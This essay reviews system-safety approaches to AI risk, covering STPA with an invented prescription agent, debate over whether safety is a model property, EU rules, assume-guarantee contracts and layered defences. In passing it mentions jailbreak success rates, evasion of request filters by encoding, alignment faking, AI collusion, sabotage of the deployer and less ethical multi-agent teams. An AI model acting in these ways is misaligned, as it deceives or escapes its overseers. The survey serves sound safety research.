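**Unsafe control actions.** An unsafe control action leads to a hazard in a particular context. The context is essential, because engineers would simply leave out an action that was always unsafe. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types and claim that no others exist. The pharmacist's actions provide an example of each:

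| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The pharmacist does not approve a draft when the patient needs the medicine and has almost run out. | H2 |
| Wrong in the context | The pharmacist approves a draft when the current record rules the medicine out. | H1 |
| Mistimed | The pharmacist approves a draft for a needed medicine several days after the patient's supply has run out. | H2 |
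| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The pharmacist lifts a hold while the record still rules the medicine out. | H1 |

The last type applies only to actions with a duration, such as a hold, which can end too soon or last too long. It doesn't apply to an approval, which happens at a single moment.

The analyst now writes a loss scenario to explain how the pharmacist could approve a medicine that the record rules out. At 9:00 the agent reads the record of a patient who takes spironolactone, a heart medicine that can raise blood potassium. The last potassium result was normal, so the agent drafts a repeat prescription and mentions the result in its summary. At 11:30 the laboratory adds a new result showing dangerously high potassium, and a doctor marks the medicine as stopped. The draft in the queue doesn't change. At 14:00 the pharmacist reads the summary, sees nothing odd and approves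 the prescription. The doctor hasn't reached the patient by phone, so the patient collects and takes the tablets and develops a dangerous heart rhythm.

Every component met its specification. The agent read the record correctly, the queue preserved the draft, the doctor updated the record, and the pharmacist followed her procedure. But the pharmacist's process model was wrong. She thought the summary described the record as it stood at 14:00, when it actually described the 9:00 version, and she received no feedback that would have corrected her.

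Suppose 2% of records change between the agent's reading and the pharmacist's approval, which makes 10 requests a day stale. The pharmacist reopens the record in half of them, so 5 stale drafts pass. They won't all harm someone, since some of the changes will be new phone numbers, but the pharmacist can't tell from the summary which changes matter.

The developer then releases a better model, which misreads 0.25% of records instead of 0.5%. This cuts misreadings from 2.5 a day to 1.25 but removes none of the 5 stale approvals. Even a model that never misread a record wouldn't remove them, because the agent had read the records behind them correctly.

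**Constraints.** Turning the unsafe control action round gives a rule for the pharmacist: she must not approve a draft when the current record rules the medicine out. By itself this is little more than an instruction to be careful. The scenario shows that she lacks the information to follow the rule reliably, so the practice needs constraints on other parts of the system:

- The prescribing software must not accept an approval if the record has changed since the agent read it.
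- When a record changes, the queue must withdraw any waiting draft for that patient, and the agent must prepare a new one.

The software could enforce the check at approval by storing the record's version number with each draft and comparing it with the current one. The withdrawal rule adds the feedback missing from the control structure. Either measure would prevent all 5 stale approvals if it worked as intended, but the practice might want both in case a notification gets lost. Neither would help if the record changed after approval, while the tablets were waiting at the counter, so the team would need to analyse that period too.

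The new constraints can also create hazards. If a seriously ill patient's record changes several times a day, the queue might keep withdrawing drafts until the medicine runs out, which is H2. The team could restrict the withdrawal rule to changes in medicines, allergies, diagnoses and test results. It would then have to check that it hadn't left out anything important, such as body weight when a dose depends on it.

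The invented numbers favour the systems view, and different ones would change the priorities. If the model misread 5% of records and only 0.1% changed before approval, halving the reading error would remove 12.5 errors a day, while the new constraints would remove one stale approval every four days. The practice should then improve the model first. It could still reach this conclusion using STPA, which would treat a misreading by the agent as another scenario for the same unsafe control action. Under either set of numbers, though, better reading would not help with records that change after the agent reads them.

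### How the view came to AI

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology who trained in control engineering, contributed to much of the work that brought Leveson's ideas to AI. In 2020 he and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, both then at the AI Now Institute, wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, the workshop paper that matched three problems from Amodei and colleagues' list with real cases.

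Raji and Dobbe's examples for safe exploration are two fatal crashes. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot in Florida hit a lorry crossing the road, after its vision system failed to distinguish the lorry's white side from the sky. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman crossing the road while the test driver was looking at her phone. Raji and Dobbe argue that both companies were in effect testing unfinished products in public and should have expected such failures. They therefore think it is more important to ask why the safeguards didn't work than what the cars failed to detect, which was the journalists' focus. Tesla's software monitored drivers' attention through how they handled the steering wheel, a method that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, found ineffective. Uber's managers could check afterwards what their test drivers had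 been doing, but rarely did.

Raji and Dobbe conclude that investigators hardly ever attribute such cases to a technological malfunction, but their evidence does not support so strong a claim. They report that the NTSB gave Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause. However, Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the same investigation at greater length and gives the driver's role as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. In Florida, a vision system that recognised the lorry might well have prevented the crash. The two cases support the weaker claim that better detection was only one of several ways to prevent the deaths.

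Raji and Dobbe's example of scalable oversight is a cancer-treatment adviser that IBM developed with a Houston hospital, which spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law kept the developers from using patient records, so they relied on medical guidelines and journal articles. The advice was often too general to help, and the project ended before any doctor trusted it enough to use it on patients. Amodei and colleagues present oversight as a problem of cost, but in Houston the law and the hospital's practices also determined what the developers could check. Raji and Dobbe also link the project's end to its inability to adapt to a new cancer drug. This part of the explanation can't be right, because they date the drug to 2018 and cite a 2017 article for the hospital's break with IBM.

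Dobbe's 2022 chapter turns seven lessons from Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* into advice about AI. One is that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". Another is that operator error is a product of the environment, so reducing errors requires changing the environment. A third is that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, especially under pressure to cut costs, so a safe design needs audits, investigations and a way to report problems after release.

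He also sets out four conditions for a controller. It needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, the ability to affect the process, a way to observe the state of the process, and a model of how it behaves. (Dobbe calls the whole set a process model, using the term more broadly than Leveson does.) The invented pharmacist has a goal and can act on it, but she can't observe that the record has changed.

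Dobbe's main public-sector example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly with the help of a risk classification system. Many families fell into debt and had to sell their homes or cars. In Dobbe's analysis, all four conditions were missing. The system used illegitimate inputs to inform decisions, had no safeguards, and did not account for how a false accusation would affect a family. He argues that if the designers had included the families' health and finances in the process they were modelling, they could have derived constraints against unjustified accusations.

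This reading is plausible, but Dobbe made it after the scandal had become public. It shows that Leveson's concepts can describe what went wrong, which is easier than finding the hazard beforehand. Dobbe warns that expecting the methods to transfer easily would be naive, because AI systems are so flexible. He adds that they always "redraw, solidify and impose power relationships", since somebody has to decide whose losses count and who should have control. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) is a later system-safety response to the International AI Safety Report, a review of AI risks by Yoshua Bengio and many other researchers.

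Rismani et al. (2022), in *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm*, interviewed 30 people in the AI industry about using STPA and an older method that examines how each component can fail. They found that both methods could help structure work on social and ethical risks, but that companies would struggle to fit them into the fast pace of machine-learning development.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, went further and carried out STPA on three AI systems. They chose systems with different kinds of model and different roles for people:

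| System | Model | Who acts on the output | An unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in premature babies | Linear regression | A doctor, who decides on tests and treatment | The system raises a false alarm that misleads the doctor. |
| Insulin dosing for people with diabetes | Reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards | A pump, without a person's approval | The pump fails to release the required dose in time. |
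| Storyboards for videos | A text-to-image model | An artist | The developers set a filter so that it lets harmful images through. |

Rismani and colleagues found that the four steps carried over with some adaptation. They had to widen the list of losses to include things such as privacy and artistic diversity. They also drew the system boundaries around processes such as data collection, development and use, because developers can choose the data and the design but have limited control over what a model learns. Each case had three boundaries, which gave nine control diagrams.

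The diagrams showed that an AI system's place in the hierarchy can change without any change to the model. The sepsis warning is feedback if doctors are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to follow it, the warning system becomes a controller that constrains them. An analyst who looked only at the model's accuracy would miss this difference, which determines whether a doctor can stop a mistaken alarm from affecting a baby's treatment.

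Some of the loss scenarios were familiar from other industries. Developers often trained a model on data that another team had collected earlier, and had no way to send questions or corrections back to that team. Users misunderstood what a system could do. In another group of scenarios, retraining, updates or new uses change a system's capabilities faster than its safeguards change. Rismani and colleagues regard this group as unique to AI. "Unique" may be too strong, since the catalyst at Moerdijk also changed after tests had shown it to be safe. AI developers may just face the problem more often.

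Their most important claim for the systems view is that an audit of the sepsis warning's model alone could find acceptable accuracy while a doctor who trusts the warning too much, or misunderstands it, still makes a wrong diagnosis. The reasoning is sound, but they didn't run such an audit or have a second team analyze the same systems with another method. One researcher did most of the analysis and checked the hazards against published work and with experts. Her sources ranged from eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people for the storyboards to a preliminary meeting and a published paper for the sepsis warning.

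Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts might make different choices, and suggest having several people analyse the same system and compare their lists. They also find that a diagram of commands and feedback represents collaboration poorly, such as when two people make a decision together. None of their three cases is an AI agent like the one in the prescription example, but they expect the method to help show where people lack control over such agents.

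## Can a model be judged safe apart from its use?

A sepsis warning tool is used for one task, so an analyst can study it together with the ward and the doctors who use it. But the developer of a general-purpose language model has to decide whether to release it before most customers have built anything with it. If safety depends on use, it is unclear what the developer can conclude from testing the model alone.

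The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think a developer can conclude very little about a model's safety apart from its use. Their essay *AI safety is not a model property* appeared in March 2024 in their newsletter AI Snake Oil (now AI as Normal Technology). They hold that, with a few exceptions, questions about safety are meaningful only when a context is specified.

### The phishing email

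Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal tricks people into opening a harmful link or attachment. A typical phishing email mentions a close project deadline and asks the recipient to open a document, as many ordinary emails between colleagues do. The malicious part is the web page or the attachment, which the criminal doesn't need to show to the model that writes the email. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that the only way to guarantee that a model refuses to write phishing emails is to have it refuse to write any emails, which would also shut out honest users such as marketing firms.

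Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people ask a model for a persuasive work email, and 10 of them are phishers whose requests read just like the rest. The model can't tell the two groups apart, so any rule it follows will refuse about the same share of each. To stop 9 of the 10 phishers, it would have to refuse about 90% of everyone, including about 8,990 honest users. The model could improve on this ratio only with more information, because better training can't teach it to distinguish requests that read the same.

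Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about disinformation. A model that refused to write anything false would still summarise real news stories accurately, and a propagandist could add the misleading context afterwards. They cite social media research which found that true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

They also apply the argument to biological weapons, where it is less convincing. They point out that instructions for creating pathogens are already on the internet, and that the hard parts are getting the materials, growing the cells and spreading the result. Most questions about these steps are ordinary biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering to be sure of never helping, but that is a very high standard. Some requests are specific enough to reveal their purpose, and a model that refused only those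 would inconvenience few biologists while making an attacker's work harder. The comparison with the internet also dates from early 2024, and a more capable model might help with steps that a web search does not.

If the model can't recognise misuse, the main defences have to be outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend putting them where attackers use the output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. A company that hosts a model can also review an account's whole history and sometimes connect it to an attack that has already happened. This is much easier than judging each request as it arrives, because the history may contain hundreds of requests.

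They would also have outsiders lead red-teaming, with the aim of giving early warning of new things attackers can do with AI. A developer has little reason to build the strongest hacking tool it can from its own model, because it might then have to admit that it is knowingly releasing something useful to hackers.

### Exceptions and accidents

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to misuse, including harmless-looking cases such as a student cheating on homework. They think the argument also applies to many accidents and other failures, "though less strongly", but they don't work this out in detail. It may be weaker there partly because a phisher hides the web page on purpose, while the owner of the refund shop wants the model to see the order record. An engineer could usually supply the context missing in an accident, but would do so through the scaffold, so accidents are still a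 reason to look beyond the model.

They also acknowledge that some content is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which they want models to refuse to produce. They had also listed intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that the model can't know whether there is consent. To avoid producing such images, the model would have to refuse all intimate images.

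Narayanan and Kapoor still think a blanket refusal of nudity is a worthwhile tradeoff, whereas a blanket refusal to write emails would be hard to justify. The model can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in either case, but wrongly refusing a harmless request matters much less for nudity than for emails. So it can make sense to train a model to refuse a type of request even when it can't make that distinction.

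### O'Keefe's reply

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) agrees with parts of the essay and disagrees with others. He thinks it sometimes makes sense to intervene at the level of the model, and sometimes at the level of the system or deployment context. He adds that choosing the best place takes skill, and that it is unhelpful to make blanket statements ruling out either option.

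O'Keefe objects to the step from "the model lacks context" to "the model is the wrong place to work". The premise about context is still true, since a phishing email still looks like an ordinary one. Narayanan and Kapoor also mean something different by "model property" than O'Keefe does. They ask whether someone can establish that a model is safe by examining it, while he asks where to intervene. Both can be right, because a model's refusal to produce nudity is a sensible intervention even though the harm depends on facts the model doesn't have.

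The part of the original argument that still holds is narrower than its title. No test of a model alone can show that people won't misuse it, and the best defence against misuse that looks like ordinary use is usually outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this position themselves when they write that aligning and red-teaming models is not useless.

Readers of AI Snake Oil raised a problem that the essay does not address. One asked what happens if a model does something malicious without any request from its user. Another accused Narayanan and Kapoor of conflating the claim that a model's properties are not enough to ensure safety with the claim that they cannot make it unsafe. This objection is strong, because a model that tended to sabotage the work of whoever deployed it could rightly be called unsafe, even though the context would affect how much damage it did. The phishing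 example does not bear on this case, which Google DeepMind's researchers would class as misalignment.

Another reader doubted that defences outside the model would work, because a filter that screens requests has to interpret them as well as the model does. Otherwise, an attacker can use a code that the model can decode and the filter can't. This is a serious worry for filters on conversations, but less so for an email scanner, which can check where a link leads without interpreting the message's text.

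### Agents with more context

The phishing argument depends on the model receiving little more than a request for text. But an agent may also read the user's files, build the fake login page and send the messages. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined an AI system that could search social media for information about a victim, write the email, take over the account, steal the data and hide the traces. A model that did all this would have plenty of evidence of what the user wanted.

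Suppose that, in the invented figures, 5 of the 10 phishers also ask the agent to build the fake login page. The agent could refuse those 5 with little harm to honest users. But the phishers could respond by building the page with other software, dividing the job between several accounts, or claiming that a company had hired them to test its staff. The original argument's second premise, that an adversary decides how much context to reveal, still holds for agents. Concealment takes more effort, though, because a phisher who divides up the job has to do more of the work. The argument therefore still holds for careful attackers but is weaker for careless ones.

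A model given more context still doesn't have a fixed level of safety. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) studied email agents that have to decide whether an incoming message is safe. He ran 220,000 evaluations, combining 11 models with 10 kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer writes for a model. The share of phishing messages that got past a single model varied with the prompt and was under 1% at its lowest. Litvak concludes that the interaction between prompt and model strongly affects security in this benchmark.

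This evidence comes from one benchmark on one task, so it doesn't establish how much prompts matter elsewhere. But a customer who read only the model's best score would learn little about an agent with a different prompt. The result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's general point in a case where the model has access to the email. It doesn't support the idea that the model is irrelevant, since Litvak found an effect of the combination of model and prompt, not of the prompt alone.

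### Upstream and downstream safety

Safety engineers have long judged products where they are used. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call this downstream safety in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Their example is a humanoid robot that could work in a care home or a factory. In the care home it moves among frail people who may behave unpredictably, so engineers must limit the force it can use. In the factory the people most at risk are probably the maintenance staff, who need a way to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

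Upstream safety is the assessment of a general model largely apart from any particular application. Developers ask, for instance, whether a model could evade human control or help someone build a bomb. McDermid and colleagues compare the two approaches:

| | Upstream | Downstream |
|---|---|---|
| How people look for risk | By measuring capabilities and considering their effects on society | By identifying hazards in a particular setting and tracing their causes |
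| Where confidence comes from | Tests and red-teaming, followed by changes to the model | Analysis of how faults, or a design that works as intended, could cause harm |
| Typical controls | Further training, input filters, monitoring | Backups with different designs, very reliable critical parts, human procedures |

The two communities also work with very different failure rates. Attempts to bypass a model's refusals may succeed in tens of percent of trials, while engineers of critical systems may aim for less than one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours. Because what counts as acceptable depends on the use, McDermid and colleagues don't conclude that the models are unacceptable.

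Engineers sometimes assess a part without knowing where it will be used. The car industry's standard ISO 26262 calls such a part a "safety element out of context". One of the three researchers advised on one such part, an electric motor. A carmaker could fit one to every wheel, fit one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or use the motors only at the back. Covering all these arrangements was more complex than analysing an actual car. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor, so covering them all would be even harder.

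McDermid and colleagues hope that upstream researchers can tell downstream engineers about the general ways in which models go wrong, which they call "deviation classes". One is distributional shift, which made the office robot's habits dangerous on a factory floor. If a self-driving car moved from France to Germany, an engineer would ask whether the road signs have the same meaning and whether they are the same size, so that the car can detect them from the same distance. The engineer could answer these questions within HAZOP (hazard and operability study), an established method that uses prompts such as "omission" and "too much" to look for dangerous departures from a design.

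The developer of the refund model could likewise warn the shop about invented order numbers, but it couldn't warn that the shop's scaffold drops old messages, because that problem arises in the shop's own system.

Information about a model's origins could also be useful. If a hospital uses one model to check another and both learned from the same data, they may make the same mistake at the same time. The hospital can't discover the shared data by inspecting its own software, so it needs the developers to disclose it.

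McDermid and colleagues treat some upstream concerns, such as the theft of a model's weights, as "particular risks", whose effects can spread widely. They compare these risks to an aircraft engine bursting and cutting power, hydraulic and fuel lines. They suggest that national AI regulators should handle risks that cross sectors and advise the regulators of individual sectors such as shipping. The sector regulators would report back any wider concerns.

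McDermid and colleagues describe the idea of deviation classes as speculative and call for research on it. They also think engineers will need to automate much of the analysis, because there are too many applications, and models change too quickly, to do it by hand.

### How EU law divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act regulates both models and systems. It sets requirements for AI systems according to their risk, and its Chapter V imposes separate obligations on companies that provide general-purpose models, as Deloitte's *The GPAI Code of Practice* explains. A firm that builds a product on another company's model may therefore have different duties from that company.

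According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the model rules took effect on 2 August 2025 and the European Commission's enforcement of them starts on 2 August 2026. The Commission can request information, demand access to a model or recall it. Providers can follow the Code of Practice or show in some other way that they comply with the rules. CSET regards the Code's safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

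That chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose drafting Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led, covers models with "systemic risk", roughly meaning that their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. It applies to providers of these models and "not AI systems". But providers who sign it accept that they should consider the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee them.

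This affects how providers test. A provider must test the model under conditions that match how it expects people to use it, for example with equivalent scaffolding or tools. It must base these conditions on the integrations that it or others are planning or considering, and on those already in use for similar models if it knows about them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model. A provider that expected customers to build agents could not rely only on tests in a plain chat window. The tests must also be as skilled at getting the most out of the model as the attackers in the provider's risk scenarios.

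Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers report about their efforts to get more out of a model when testing it for dangerous capabilities. One way is to vary how much computing the model can use during a test. The comparison gives examples from cyber evaluations, with flexible limits on how much text a model can process, and from evaluations of chemical and biological risks, with results based on five attempts.

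Before release, the provider sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model. In it, the provider has to explain its assumptions about how others will use the model and build it into AI systems, and how uncertain those assumptions are. The provider must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for calling the risk acceptable would no longer hold. This is a sensible answer to Narayanan and Kapoor, because it replaces a claim that the model is safe with a claim that its risk is acceptable under stated conditions. After release, the provider has to keep monitoring the model, including inside any AI systems the provider itself runs.

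According to the same website's summary, the Code's transparency chapter also calls for providers to give relevant information to companies that intend to build the model into their AI systems. This creates a way to pass on the warnings that McDermid and colleagues have in mind, but a developer may still not know which weaknesses matter to a particular customer.

Samwald and colleagues also include a non-technical measure, which is to promote a healthy risk culture within the provider. A report on mitigations from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers the model and system levels but leaves out safety culture and risk governance.

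The Code's safety chapter still centres on the model. For the main systemic risks, providers must define risk levels by what the model can do, and may add other measures. The chapter does list human oversight, access to tools and interactions with other AI systems among the possible sources of risk. However, a provider can only test the arrangements it foresees or learns about, and many customers will change their prompts, tools and staffing after the provider finishes its report.

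## Do maps by component and layer miss hazards that arise from interactions?

A developer can test a model, an engineer can test the scaffold, and a manager can check that staff follow their procedures. A component-layer map suits this division of labour because it gives each of them a separate list of tasks. If they all succeed, every component meets its own safety specification, but the whole system may still lack the safety property its stakeholders want.

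The imaginary refund shop is a counterexample. Its scaffold, model and clerk all met their specifications, but the shop paid a second refund after the scaffold dropped the record of the first. None of the three specifications limits what the shop pays out on an order.

### Six components and 57 groups

A map might have one cell for each of six components: data, model, scaffold, tools, people and organisation. Those components form 57 groups of two or more (2⁶ = 64 possible selections, minus the six single components and the empty selection), of which 15 are pairs. The double refund belongs to a group of three, since the shop would have paid only once if any one of the scaffold, the model or the clerk had behaved differently. The map can record it only by filing it under one of the three.

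The 57 groups are places to look for hazards, and most of them are probably harmless. Giving each group its own cell wouldn't help, because twenty components form 190 pairs and more than a million groups in all, and nobody would use a map that large. Anyone looking for interaction hazards needs a way to choose which groups to examine, and a list of components doesn't provide one.

Some classifications include interactions. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) has one row for an agent together with its tools and environment, and others for agents that interact locally, in groups and across whole populations. But these rows describe general kinds of interaction, and an engineer at the refund shop could read all of them without noticing that the shop's message limit conflicts with its refund rule.

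### The missing requirement

Defenders of component-layer maps can reasonably reply that once an interaction hazard is known, it can always be described as a missing requirement on a component. For example, the scaffold should have kept every refund record, and the anti-theft device in the rental cars should have allowed for a moving ferry. Each of these requirements fits in a single cell. A map that also recorded the assumptions built into each component about the others could therefore cover interactions without a separate heading.

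Engineers can state such assumptions exactly in an assume-guarantee contract, a pair (A, G) in which A is what a component assumes about its environment and G is what it guarantees. Under the standard definition, set out in *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023), a component meets the contract if G holds in every environment that satisfies A, and the contract requires nothing of it in other environments. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies the idea to an AI agent's tool calls. In one of its examples, the agent guarantees to issue refunds only within the authorised limit, assuming that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information.

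The model in the imaginary shop could have this contract:

- A₁: The conversation shows every earlier refund on the order.
- G₁: The model proposes no second refund.

The shop as a whole has to guarantee G, that no order receives a second refund. Incer and colleagues describe an operation called the quotient, which takes the contract for the whole and the contract for one part and gives the contract for whatever is missing. If the shop's overall contract makes no assumptions, the rest of the shop must guarantee

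A₁ ∩ (G ∪ ¬G₁).

The scaffold must show the model every earlier refund, and it must not pay a second refund unless the model has proposed one. It violates the first requirement whenever it drops a refund record. An engineer could have worked out these requirements before the shop opened, and they lead to a specific change in one component.

Contracts can express interaction hazards, as the reply claims, but somebody first had to state that no order may receive a second refund and that the model relies on a complete record. Without the first statement, the calculation has no contract for the whole system to start from. Without the second, the model's contract appears to hold everywhere and the shop looks safe. The model also relies on many other things, such as nobody paying refunds over the phone, and the contract contains only the assumptions that somebody thought of. Assumptions that everyone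 shares are especially easy to leave out, such as the belief among everyone involved at Shell Moerdijk that the catalyst could not react with the liquid.

It is also unclear who would find the missing requirement. The model's developer has never seen the scaffold. The scaffold's engineer knows that it drops messages but may not know that the refund rule depends on them. The clerk sees one complaint at a time. Each could complete a separate checklist without learning what the others know, so the shop needs to assign someone to compare the checklists or use a method such as STPA that starts from the losses.

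Even a complete set of contracts is only as accurate as its writers' description of the world. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a payment that an agent's records show as within budget, although the service may have charged additional fees. Someone has to check assumptions like the accuracy of those records for each deployment. Some conditions can also be hard to express in a contract. Incer and colleagues' tool at first handled contracts made of linear inequalities, which suit quantities such as temperature and voltage better than concepts such as a "valid complaint".

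Because a trained model can't guarantee much with certainty, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) attaches probabilities to the contracts. In its example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms before 15:00. The first layer checks the robot's plan against the caregiver's instructions and the applicable rules. The second checks current conditions and removes Room 15 because of a clinical procedure there. The third controls the robot's movements. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption, so the scheme is organised by layer but still records how the layers depend on each other.

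If each of the three guarantees in such a chain holds 99% of the time, all three hold together at least 97% of the time, however their failures are related. This is because the chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum of the three 1% failure rates. The scheme is a proposal and not yet a tested product, and Bensalem and colleagues regard extending it to groups of agents as the most important remaining work.

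### Layers that miss the same things

The robot needs all three of its layers to work, but developers also stack safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Safety engineers call this defence in depth, and Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to it. A map can list refusal training, an input filter and account monitoring in separate rows. But the value of stacking them depends on whether they miss the same things, which the rows don't show.

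If each of three layers misses 10% of attacks and the misses are independent, 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), or 10 in 10,000, get past all three.

Now suppose that half of each layer's misses come from one shared cause, such as a language that none of the layers handles well. All three layers then fail together on 5% of attacks, and their other misses coincide on only about 0.01% more. About 500 attacks in 10,000 get through, although each layer tested separately would still miss 10%. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would barely help, but removing the shared cause would reduce the number that get through to one or two.

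Dung and Mai wanted to know how far techniques for aligning models have the same weaknesses. They chose seven techniques and seven failure modes, by which they mean conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. Examples are AI capabilities advancing very far or in sudden jumps, and models starting to pretend to be aligned early in their development. They judged from theory and published work, without running experiments, whether each technique was prone to each failure mode.

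Three techniques that are easy to add to current training share almost all their failure modes. In the first, people rate a model's outputs and training rewards what they prefer. In the second, another model rates the outputs by following written rules. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. Dung and Mai consider the second and third prone to the same six failure modes. They consider the first prone to all of these except collusion between AI systems, because it involves no second AI system.

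Other combinations look better, such as debate and representation engineering. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and in representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai identify only one failure mode to which both are clearly prone, in which a model generalises from its training in dangerous ways. They think researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

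They call their analysis a first attempt, and its individual entries are not very dependable. For example, their summary table lists iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, as prone to neither deception nor collusion, but their text says it may be prone to both. Two techniques that share a failure mode may also fail on different occasions, so the table doesn't give a number for the calculation above, though it does give a reason to doubt the 0.1%. Most component-layer maps would put all three cheap techniques under "model", and someone who counted them as three separate protections would probably overestimate how much they protect.

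In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that there is no feasible way to validate that components fail independently, and no strong reason to believe they do, because some situations are hard for every component. They still recommend layers. Nuclear plants, for example, usually have a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe bounds, and a shutdown system. The limitation system almost certainly makes emergency shutdowns less frequent, but the safety case rests on the shutdown system, which engineers have built to a much higher standard, rather than on multiplying the three systems' failure rates.

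Layers can also interfere with one another. A self-driving car's main software may have to choose a worse manoeuvre over a safe one to avoid setting off an emergency brake that triggers easily. Bloomfield and Rushby also describe how the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona combined cameras, radar and lidar. Its sensors began to detect her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the car kept switching between their different classifications of her, so its tracking software never determined where she was going. Better classification by any sensor might have helped, as might a better way of combining the sensors.

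### A model alone and a model with a user

Bloomfield and Rushby say that unexpected interactions between correctly working components often cause failures in complex systems. But in most of their report they concentrate on faulty AI components, because current AI is unreliable enough to be a major source of failures by itself. Experiments can measure how much tests of individual components reveal about the whole system.

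The largest experiment discussed here concerns medical advice. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios. In one, a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home.

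| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with a model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

Information got lost in both directions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their rate when tested alone, partly because users left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users then had trouble picking out the good suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users' final answers were only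 slightly better, with 39% of the conditions correct.

The comparison is a little unfair to the users, because the models tested alone received the doctors' full text and the question together, while users had to decide which details mattered and type them in. But the result is useful for the same reason, since real patients don't arrive with a doctor's summary. The models also made mistakes. When two users described very similar symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The hazard therefore came only partly from the interaction, but the result does show that a model can do very well alone and poorly with a user.

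Bean and colleagues also checked two cheaper tests that a developer might use instead of testing with real people. On questions from a medical exam benchmark, models sometimes scored above 80% on a topic where their users scored below 20%. When a second language model played the patient, it found a relevant condition 61% of the time, but its results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

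The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and today's models are much more capable. They expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. A better model might ask users about symptoms they left out, which would close part of the gap by changing one component. A developer would still need to test the model with people to find out whether the gap had narrowed.

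### One agent and a team of nine

A user may be tired or bad at describing symptoms, so it is perhaps unsurprising that people change the result. Teams of copies of one model are a harder test, because all the members have the same training. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives may still produce disastrous outcomes together. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) builds on earlier evidence that groups of models can develop a shared bias when the individual models have none. By 2024, researchers had also shown that an attacker can get a harmful result by combining models that are each safe. More recently, researchers have tested teams in which no member is trying to do harm.

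*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams that used the same model on 12 tasks. Ten tasks were to write business proposals in situations that tempt a firm to behave badly, such as raising a bank's profits from loans, and two were to write software. A language model graded the ethics of the proposals against Anthropic's published principles for Claude, while Shen and colleagues scored the software by running it on test data. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams generally did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about 22% of the difference on the proposals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams found the same pattern, with average ethics scores of 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for teams,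 on a 0 to 1 scale.

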